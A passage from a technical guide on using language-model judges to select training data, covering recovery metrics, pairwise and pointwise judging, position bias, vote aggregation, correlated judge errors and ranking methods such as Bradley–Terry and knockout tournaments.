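Landesberg applied these measures to GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four serious candidate answers: two from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Result |
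|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Tie rate | 66.5% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%) |

Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which made up 81% of the variance in the reference labels and 74% in the judge's scores. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and two or more candidates almost always tied for the top score. Rescaling the scores can't fix this because it doesn't change their order. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges this way, overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, but recovery did not improve.

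Adding easy comparisons makes a judge look better. When each set included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, but it was no better at telling the other four answers apart.

### Would pairwise judging fix it?

GPT-5 performed much better when asked to choose between two answers than when asked to score each one separately. On 7,000 matched pairs, Landesberg found that direct choices reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels had not, the direct choice was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often distinguish between answers it had scored equally. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones with an unhelpful answer, which raise both recovery figures.

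Choosing between two candidates is easier than choosing among four. Pairwise judging lost its advantage in a stricter test, in which the judge compared all six pairs of candidates for each prompt and Landesberg counted the tokens.

| Judge | Method | Recovery | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | Pointwise | 26.2% | 199,087 |
| | All six pairs | 12.3% | 478,549 |
| | Pairs, same tokens as pointwise | 14.5% | |
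| GPT-5, 40 prompts | Pointwise | 79.8% | 180,389 |
| | All six pairs | 68.6% | 370,950 |
| | Pairs, same tokens as pointwise | 73.2% | |

These samples are small, and GPT-5's pointwise recovery here is nearly four times its figure on the 5,000 prompts, so neither number reliably predicts its recovery elsewhere. A larger comparison on 3,741 prompts favoured pairwise judging, by 51.3% to 20.7%, with verdicts combined by Borda count (a points system), but almost none of those prompts had verdicts on all six pairs. Because the results conflict, a developer has to try both methods on the actual candidates.

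The same study found that a judge's token probabilities can overstate how likely an answer is to win. In 490 comparisons, answers to which GPT-5 gave an average token probability of 0.98 won only 61% of the time. Asking the model to state a probability gave more accurate estimates, with answers at an average stated probability of 0.88 winning 76% of the time.

### How much correlation is enough

Landesberg also scored five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

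| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to within-prompt correlation in every row, as a simple model predicts. If quality and scores are normally distributed within each prompt, on the same scale, with correlation ρ and no ties, then a candidate whose score is s units above average has an expected quality ρs units above average. The highest score is, on average, as far above the mean as the highest quality, so the judge's choice gains ρ times as much as the best choice would, and recovery equals ρ.

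Real judges differ from this ideal, partly because of ties. Landesberg estimated what best-of-4 selection on this kind of data requires. The middle column shows accuracy on pairs, counting each tie as half right.

| Within-prompt correlation needed | Pair accuracy needed | Target recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 54% | 25% |
| 0.42 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.76 | 69% | 75% |
| 0.92 | 76% | 90% |

The estimates are rough. GPT-5's correlation of 0.27 should have given more than 25% recovery, but the actual figure was 21%. Landesberg suggests that selection becomes useful in practice at a correlation of about 0.4.

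The reference labels are another weakness. They are scores that came with the dataset, and Landesberg treats them as a proxy for true quality. Random errors in these labels make recovery look too low, because the top-labeled candidate ranks first partly through a favorable random error that no judge could have predicted. This noise may explain some of the missing 79%.

The candidates also came from several model setups, whereas training data usually come from one. A pilot closer to that case used four answers per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the reference labels. Overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, too few to establish how low recovery usually is, but it gives no reason to assume a judge will do better on samples from a single model.

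Consistency tests support the same conclusion. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of different strength. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, to imitate rejection sampling. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard version. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

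### When better verdicts do not give a better model

Recovery describes the selected data, but the developer cares about the model trained on them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate judging leads to better training. Their training results come from reinforcement learning, not from selecting data beforehand, but they are relevant to selection because both methods depend on differences between candidates for the same prompt. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples eight responses to each question and rewards each relative to the others.

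The judges checked medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria written for each question. The researchers changed one feature of the judging format at a time and trained two small Qwen models with each version. They measured accuracy against labels from three stronger models.

| Change of format | Accuracy of the verdicts | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Mixed: usually higher with the smaller judge, lower with the larger | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
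| Verdict first, then critique | Highest of three formats in 5 of 8 settings | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call instead of one call each | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in only 6 of 16 |

Ratings produced the clearest mismatch between the judge's accuracy and the trained models' performance. With the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings lowered accuracy in all four settings, yet the trained models did better in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller judge, ratings raised accuracy in three of four settings, but the trained models did better in only three of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overall advantage of ratings to finer distinctions, since ratings left fewer responses with identical rewards in every setting. This fits the trouble ties caused in Landesberg's experiment.

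The mismatch is smaller than it seems, because many of the trained models' gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The accuracy figures for the two formats also measure different things, since a rating earns partial credit for being close to the reference score, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong.

Developers of prompted judges must choose whether the judge writes its critique before or after its verdict. Writing the critique after the verdict worked better most often with the smaller judge, possibly because a weak model's mistaken critique misleads its verdict. Developers using a small judge therefore have reason to test both orders, but this result does not overturn the gains that stronger models get from reasoning first.

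Zhang and colleagues also tested best-of-n selection without training. A judge chose among 4 to 40 answers, and a separate, larger model graded the choice. The selected answers beat a single sample in all 32 settings, and the average gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. Both the judge and the grader had the criteria for each question, which most developers lack. More candidates do not always help. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that the gap between reward models' choices and perfect selection often widened as the number of candidates grew.

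### What the public benchmarks test

Developers can test a judge on a public benchmark without labelling data themselves. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is close to selection in format because the judge must usually find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the judge must rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

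*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) tests whether a judge can recognize a correct answer, using pairs built from difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It contains 350 pairs written by GPT-4-class models and 270 by Claude 3 models, according to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026). When the benchmark appeared, GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance.

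Scores have risen a great deal since then. The first five rows below come from *CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), and the last comes from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026). The two studies used different subsets of the benchmarks, so small differences between their scores mean little.

| Judge | RewardBench 2, one of four | RewardBench 2, pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
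| Random choice | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Length rule | 22.3% | 41.8% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 67.5% | 75.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 73.2% | 82.7% | 61.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, reward model | 87.6% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Kimi K3, prompted | | 94.4% | 93.5% |

A small reward model matches a strong general model on RewardBench 2 pairs but falls well behind it on JudgeBench, so a developer selecting solutions to hard problems should give JudgeBench more weight. A score also depends on the prompt as well as the model, as Morandi's 14-point gain from prompting alone showed.

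There is good evidence that a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it selects outputs in some tasks. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 outputs from one 8-billion-parameter model, on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. Most of the tasks had checkable answers, as in mathematics and code, so the result is weaker evidence for advice or creative writing. The scores were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning, especially when the reward model and the model in training had different origins. An earlier study of the same question, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and their results in reinforcement learning.

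A benchmark can show which judge is better without predicting how well it will do on other candidates. On 300 RewardBench 2 prompts, pointwise scores in Landesberg's tests recovered 86.7% of the possible gain, about four times the figure for the Chatbot Arena candidates. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), four general reward models chose among up to 64 outputs imitating particular people's writing, and the best captured at most 23% of the possible gain in similarity to a reference text. On one dataset of short texts, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model's choices got worse as the number of outputs grew. Benchmarks are useful for shortlisting judges, which the developer can then test on the actual candidates.

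### An audit to run before selection

The following audit takes a few days, most of it spent on labels.

1. Draw at least 200 prompts at random from those intended for training. Generate candidates with the same model, settings and number per prompt as the real run. Don't add weak answers to widen the range.
2. Run the judge on every pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. Count cycles as well, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For a pointwise judge, count ties. These checks need no labels and can rule out a bad judge early, but a judge that always prefers the longer answer would pass them.
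3. Have careful annotators grade every candidate without seeing the judge's verdicts. Recovery requires a grade for each candidate, so a label on the best one alone gives only top-1 accuracy.
4. Run the full selection procedure, including the way it combines votes and breaks ties. Calculate within-prompt correlation, tie rate, top-1 accuracy and recovery.
5. Calculate the same figures for the longest candidate and for a cheaper judge. Compare pointwise and pairwise judging at equal cost.
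6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, since candidates for the same prompt are not independent. Repeat the calculation on a thousand such resamples and take the middle 95% of the results.

If the developer needs a judge only to discard failures, a cheaper one may be enough. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), cheap judges did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at passing or failing proofs, but their rank correlation with human scores was 0.62 to 0.68, compared with 0.715 for Opus.

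The number of labelled prompts determines how small a difference the audit can detect. Using labels for a random 500 of the 5,000 prompts and the judge's scores for the rest, Landesberg estimated recovery at 23.2%, with an interval from 17.3% to 29.1%. Scaling up the interval for the full set gives roughly ±11 points for 200 labelled prompts without any unlabelled ones. That is enough to tell a useful judge from a nearly random one, but not to separate two similar judges.

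Suppose random choice yields an average quality of 0.62, the judge's choice 0.70 and the best candidates 0.80. The judge recovers 0.08 of a possible 0.18 gain, or 44%. If the longest candidates average 0.69, choosing by length recovers 39%, and an audit of 200 prompts is unlikely to show that the judge does better. If the possible gain were only 0.02, even perfect selection would barely improve the data, and the developer would do better to generate more varied candidates.

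A judge that fails may detect the right differences but weight them wrongly. Cao and colleagues asked 21 judges to compare responses on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and detail. When they excluded two judges with severe position bias, they found that judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of these narrower comparisons. They then used labelled pairs to weight each quality, without retraining any judge, and average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With only 256 labels from each dataset, the four judges they tested gained 1.7 to 4.1 points. A developer could use the audit's labels to reweight the qualities, but would then need a fresh set to test the adjusted judge.

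## Combining votes and ranking the candidates

In the running example, the judge has compared the eight candidates for each of 1,000 prompts and returned 56,000 votes. The developer now has to combine the votes into a verdict on each pair, then use the verdicts to rank the candidates. A poor method at either step can lose much of the information in the votes.

### Showing each pair in both orders

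Position bias is strong enough to decide many close comparisons. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. They kept the summaries nearly equal in length and showed each pair in both orders. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, 24% to 53% of pairs got contradictory verdicts because the judge picked the same position both times.

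Other tests have found similar rates. Feng and colleagues measured inconsistency rates of 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Stronger models are also inconsistent when the candidates are long. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory judgments on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset.

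The direction of position bias can change with the prompt, so a developer can't correct for it by always discounting the first position. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever was second on 1%. When the article came after them, it chose the first on 7% and the second on 25.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

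Showing each pair in both orders cancels the bias if it is equally strong each time. Suppose d is the judge's underlying preference for candidate A, and b is the advantage of being shown first, both measured in log-odds:

P(A is better, with A shown first) = σ(d + b)

P(A is better, with A shown second) = σ(d − b)

With d = 0.4 and b = 1, the two probabilities are 0.80 and 0.35. If the developer records only the votes, the candidates tie with one each. The average of the two probabilities is 0.58, which preserves the judge's mild preference for A. Averaging the log-odds gives (d + b + d − b) / 2 = d, which removes the bias. Showing each pair once in a random order halves the number of judge calls, but it only balances the bias across the whole dataset, and the random order still decides the winner of many individual pairs.

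Another approach is to let the judge call two candidates equal. Zarei and colleagues found that adding this option alone made judges' verdicts differ between the two orders more often in six of eight settings, partly because a judge would name a winner in one order and answer "equal" in the other. When judges assessed each criterion separately, adding both the option and a written analysis of each summary before the verdict reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%. But these judges called 51% to 67% of pairs equal in both orders and picked the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%. With the written analysis but no "equal" option, they picked the same winner in both orders on 37% to 73% of pairs.

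A judge that usually picks neither candidate is little help to a developer who has to choose one. Asking it to choose with the candidates in each order, then averaging the probabilities, keeps more of the useful information. Having the judge reason first also helps, and in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's consistency across orders from 83% to 91%.

### Asking the same judge again

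The developer can also ask the judge about the same pair several times, with some randomness in its output, and take the majority verdict. This reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct a mistake the judge tends to repeat. Suppose A is better, but the judge has a 70% chance of choosing B each time. The majority of nine votes will then be wrong about 90% of the time.

The gains from combining judgments vary. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, combining three judgments raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy from 79.1% to 80.0% at three times the compute. Turning on reasoning raised accuracy far more and used less compute. Morandi's gain of almost four points came from combining ten judgments by a judge that wrote out its reasoning, which can differ each time.

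When a judge exposes its token probabilities, the developer can average over its possible verdicts without sampling. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking the judge's most likely verdict with averaging all possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. For pointwise and pairwise scoring, averaging worked better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, probably because a judge that has already reasoned to a verdict has little uncertainty left to average. A developer can therefore reasonably have the judge answer immediately and average over its possible verdicts, or have it reason first and sample several verdicts if the budget allows.

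### Adding other judges

Different models should make different mistakes, so a vote among them could correct more errors than repeated votes from one. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844

With five such judges, the figure is 89.6%.

A simple majority works less well when the judges differ in quality. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the best judge alone. For independent judges with known accuracies, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). The 90% judge gets a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each, so the best judge always outvotes them.

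The developer can estimate these accuracies from the labelled pairs in the audit. Without labels, the usual method is Dawid–Skene, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for human observers. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional label.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates against those labels.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
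4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method estimates separate error rates for pairs where the first candidate is better and pairs where the second is, so it can detect when a judge favours one position, provided the developer records votes by position.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six judges with independent errors and found that weights learned this way clearly beat a simple majority vote when the judges differed in quality. But estimating the error rates takes a lot of data. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a different weighting model, reports that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. AGORA also learns only from the judges' outputs, so it inherits any bias they all share.

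More flexible combiners learn from examples. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) predicts how reliable each judge will be on a particular item, keeps the most reliable ones and weights their scores accordingly. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* trains a small model to predict a preference from the outputs of several judges, each with its own rubric. These combiners are suitable when, for instance, one judge is better on factual questions and another on style.

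### When judges make the same mistakes

The 84.4% figure for three judges depends on their errors being independent. Suppose instead that every judge is right 95% of the time on 60% of the pairs but only 45% on the rest, perhaps because the worse candidate sounds more confident. Each judge's average accuracy is still 75%.

| Number of judges | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, same difficult pairs |
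|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| 9 | 95.1% | 75.1% |

Adding judges makes the majority almost certain to be right on the easy pairs, but more likely to be wrong on the hard ones. With nine judges, the two effects nearly cancel.

Real panels show a similar pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The study marks where each judge was wrong, measures the average correlation φ between the judges' errors, and estimates how many independent votes the panel is worth:

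effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, the correlation between judges (φ) was 0.44, so nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. At the same correlation, five judges would be equivalent to about 1.8 votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to less than 2.3.

| Method on the RewardBench pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of nine | 92.7% |
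| Dawid–Skene | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority if errors were independent | 99.5% |

Finding the best judge requires gold labels, but a developer who has run an audit already has some. The weighted vote also used gold labels but still did worse than the best judge.

Kohli also tested the panel on inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On one set, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Asking the judges to reason first increased the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies.

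Shared errors can also make Dawid–Skene fail. Suppose two of three judges always give the same verdict. They form the majority on every pair, so the method treats them as perfect and counts the third judge as wrong whenever it disagrees, even if it is the most accurate of the three. On one of Kohli's inference datasets, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, below the simple majority's 72.0%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in estimators that assume independent errors.

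*SLMJury* (2026) found little benefit from using panels of smaller models to judge whether answers were correct. The best three-judge panel drawn from the top five judges scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, and cost three times as much. No debate between judges outscored its strongest participant.

Studies of models answering questions, rather than judging answers, suggest why judges make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture were more likely to agree when both were wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, which limits the gain from combining the best ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly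 by at least one model.

Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with equally capable ones. When the groups decided by majority vote, the diverse ones gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the differences were small. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 instead of 9.9. A panel is therefore worth paying for only if it beats the best single judge on the developer's own labelled pairs.

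### Agreement is not accuracy

Without gold labels, developers often treat agreement between judges as evidence that their verdicts are right. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students and six language models compare two responses to each of 300 prompts in Chinese. The students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of the comparisons. Most pairs of models agreed on more than 90%, and no pair agreed on less than 89.6%.

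Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. The relevant evidence is the models' agreement with students, which ranged from 74% to 90%. The models' agreement with one another adds little, because it would also be high if they made the same mistakes. For example, two judges that are each right on 75% of pairs would agree on 62.5% of pairs if their errors were independent, but on every pair if their errors were identical.

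The gap between students and models is also hard to interpret. The students could declare a tie, which gave them an extra way to disagree. They may also have valued different things in a response, and a panel of similar models would not reflect such differences.

### From pairs to an order

Once each pair has its votes, the developer can rank the candidates. Suppose a prompt has four candidates and six votes on each pair, three in each order. Each row of this table shows how many votes a candidate won against the others.

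| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Total wins | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 11 | 0.83 |
| C | 3 | 1 | – | 4 | 8 | 0.49 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 5 | 0.28 |

The simplest method is to add up each candidate's wins, which is a form of Borda count. Candidate A comes first with 12 wins. The developer can also add up probabilities instead of votes, so that a clear preference counts more than a marginal one.

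The last column comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The fitting procedure looks for strengths at which each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With the strengths above, A should win 6 × (1 / 1.83 + 1 / 1.49 + 1 / 1.28) votes, or about 12, which matches its total. To find the strengths, a program starts with equal values and repeatedly updates each one:

new p_i = (wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of n_ij / (p_i + p_j))

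Here n_ij is the number of votes on the pair. The model doesn't reproduce every result, because it fits all the results with a single strength per candidate. For example, it predicts about 4 wins for A against C, but A won 3.

If every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry and total wins always give the same order. Bradley–Terry becomes useful when some pairs have fewer votes or none. Suppose the calls for A against D failed. A loses its five wins over D, the weakest candidate, and drops to third place with 7 wins, behind B's 11 and C's 8. Dividing wins by votes moves A up to second, with 58% to B's 61%. Bradley–Terry accounts for A having faced only the stronger opponents and puts it first again, with strengths of 1, 0.92, 0.55 and 0.35 for A, B, C and D.

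When each pair has only two votes, a candidate can easily win every vote, and its strength then has no finite value. The usual fix is to add a small fraction of a win to both sides of every pair before fitting.

Some ranking systems use Elo ratings, which *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes as updating after each comparison. The result can depend on the order of the comparisons, so Elo has little advantage when all the votes are already available. Bradley–Terry can also include a separate reliability estimate for each judge. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), a weighted version matched or beat the unweighted one at every sample size, but its advantage shrank as the number of judges grew. That study ranked 45 models, which provided far more data for estimating reliability than a handful of candidates for one prompt would.

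### Cycles

Now suppose C wins four of its six votes against A. The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the three candidates form a cycle. A and B tie with 11 wins each, and C has 9. Bradley–Terry also gives A and B equal strengths. The developer can collect more votes comparing A and B, pick A because it beat B directly, or choose between them at random.

Counting wins can still produce a usable result when the judge's preferences form cycles. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that the candidate with the most wins is always acceptable if the judge correctly decides every pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable candidate. Suppose three of eight candidates are acceptable. Each beats all five unacceptable ones, so it wins at least five pairs, while an unacceptable candidate wins at most four. Cycles among the acceptable candidates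 therefore do no harm, but the guarantee does not hold if the judge often confuses acceptable candidates with unacceptable ones.

Estimates of how common cycles are depend heavily on how a cycle is defined. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) represented the verdicts for each question as a graph, with an arrow for every preference, and looked for groups of three or more responses in which a path of arrows leads from each response to every other. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68% of responses belonged to such a group.

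That figure includes many ties. Yu and colleagues treated a pair as tied, with arrows in both directions, when swapping the order changed the verdict. A group therefore counts as cyclic if A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. The first version of the example above would count as cyclic, although its majority verdicts contain no strict cycle. Zarei and colleagues counted only strict cycles, and only among triples where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. This left only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples in each setting, and at most 1.7% of those were cyclic. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which ties caused 85% to 90% of such inconsistencies. Most apparent cycles therefore seem to come from pairs the judge can barely separate.

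Yu and colleagues used the graphs to clean the data for training a new judge. Within each cyclic group, they ordered the responses by number of wins and dropped the verdicts that contradicted that order, which removed about 20% of the data. Training on the cleaned data instead of all the verdicts reduced the share of responses in cyclic groups from 64.3% to 50.5%, while dropping a random 20% had little effect. Accuracy improved much less, as agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. A developer who only wants the best candidate can rely on the win count, which the cleaning method also uses to break cycles.

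### What each ranking method costs

Comparing every pair becomes expensive as the number of candidates grows. The table gives the cost of several methods for eight candidates and 1,000 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

| Method | Pairs per prompt | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | – | 8,000 |
| Knockout tournament | 7 | 14,000 |
| Comparison with one fixed candidate | 7 | 14,000 |
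| Swiss tournament, three rounds | 12 | 24,000 |
| Merge sort | at most 17 | at most 34,000 |
| All pairs | 28 | 56,000 |

With 30 candidates per prompt, the top of the range Meta gave for Llama 3, comparing every pair would take 435 comparisons, while a knockout tournament would take 29.

A knockout pairs up the candidates and drops the loser of each match until one remains. It needs few comparisons, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. If the best of eight has an 80% chance of winning each match, it wins all three rounds only 51% of the time. Deciding each match by a majority of three independent votes would raise this to 72%, though repeated votes from the same judge would help less.

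When preferences form a cycle, the winner of a knockout can depend entirely on the draw. In the example with the cycle, if A meets B and C meets D, A and C reach the final and C wins. If A meets C first, B wins, and if A meets D first, A wins. A knockout also doesn't identify the worst candidate, which a developer may want as the rejected half of a preference pair.

Knockouts nevertheless work reasonably well in some tests. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) decided each match by majority vote across different aspects of the solutions and found that early elimination of strong candidates was rarely a problem. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), the surviving answers became more accurate with each round of a knockout among eight candidates. Both studies used mathematics problems, where a correct answer often has a clear advantage over a wrong one. A knockout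 would be more likely to go wrong with closely matched summaries or advice.

In a Swiss tournament, every candidate plays the same number of rounds against opponents with similar results so far, and nobody is eliminated. *HumorRank* (2026) uses this method to compare models that write jokes, then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the results, which corrects for some candidates having faced stronger opponents.

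It is less clear when pairwise methods work better than pointwise scores. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a strong pointwise grader chose better proofs than either a knockout tournament or a comparison of all pairs. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) found the opposite in reinforcement learning for long-form writing, where models trained with pairwise rewards scored 46.25 and those trained with pointwise rewards scored 38.98. Using tournaments among small groups added about six more points, with 21 judge calls per prompt instead of 28. Landesberg's recovery results were also mixed, so the judge's quality probably matters more than the format.

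### Comparing everything with one candidate

Judging every candidate against the same fixed one takes as few comparisons as a knockout tournament and gives every candidate a score, but the scores contain little information. With a single vote per pair, each candidate either wins or loses, so many tie. If the fixed candidate is very weak or very strong, nearly all the others get the same result.

The choice of fixed candidate can also change the winner. In the original four-candidate example, A looks best when D is fixed, because A wins five votes against D while B and C win four each. When C is fixed, B looks best, because it wins five votes against C while A wins three.

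*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of comparisons affects a trained model. It used online DPO, which generates and judges new outputs throughout training, so the experiment is closer to reinforcement learning than to selecting data beforehand. The 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 16 continuations of each text, and a judge rated their safety and compared their quality. In one version, the judge compared all the continuations and the original text with one another, and each one's wins were averaged. In the other, it compared the continuations only with the original text.

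| Measure | All pairs | Original text as fixed comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Quality win rate, ordinary texts | 73.6% | 59.6% |
| Quality win rate, unsafe texts | 77.7% | 51.9% |
| Safety score | 91.1 | 89.0 |

The win rates are against the model before this training. The fixed comparison lost most of the gain in quality, while the safety score fell much less, probably because the judge rated safety separately for each continuation. Tan and colleagues also found worse results with fixed comparisons in their other settings, and left faster judging as an open question. A developer selecting data beforehand can run the comparisons once, so fixed comparisons save less than they would during training and are harder to justify.

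### Sorting and stopping early

A developer can also save calls by choosing each comparison based on earlier results. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, do this to rank whole models from human votes. They use a standard sorting algorithm to choose which two models to compare next, then collect votes on that pair until the evidence clearly favours one model. They also choose prompts likely to show a difference between them.

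The stopping rule resembles a series of bets. The method keeps a running total for each model, starting at 1. A vote for a model multiplies its total by a number above 1, and a vote against multiplies it by a number below 1. When either total reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of error, the method declares that model the winner. For an error rate of 5%, the total must reach 20. The method also accepts a higher chance of error on pairs that would take a lot of resources to settle or where a mistake would matter little.

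| Dataset | Models | Share of votes used | Agreement with all votes | Bradley–Terry on all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

These results are for the quicksort version. A random order would agree with about 50% of the votes, so the method kept most of the achievable agreement with a small fraction of the computation.

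The savings would be smaller when ranking candidates for a single prompt. Comparing two models involves votes on many prompts, and the method saves most by stopping before it has used them all, but each pair in the running example has only two votes. When there are no prompts to choose from, each vote can at most double a model's total, so reaching 20 would take at least five calls even if the votes were unanimous. Sorting can still help, since merge sort needs at most 17 of the 28 pairs for eight candidates. Early stopping makes sense only if the developer already plans to collect many votes on each pair. It would then establish which candidate the judge prefers, but the judge could still be wrong.

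## Choosing which candidates become training examples

The developer in the running example now has eight ranked candidates for each of 1,000 prompts and must decide which of the 8,000 outputs to train on. Different selection rules can produce very different datasets from the same scores. Here are a judge's scores for a smaller case with four prompts and four candidates per prompt.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
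|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a synonym for "quick" | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Summarize an email | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
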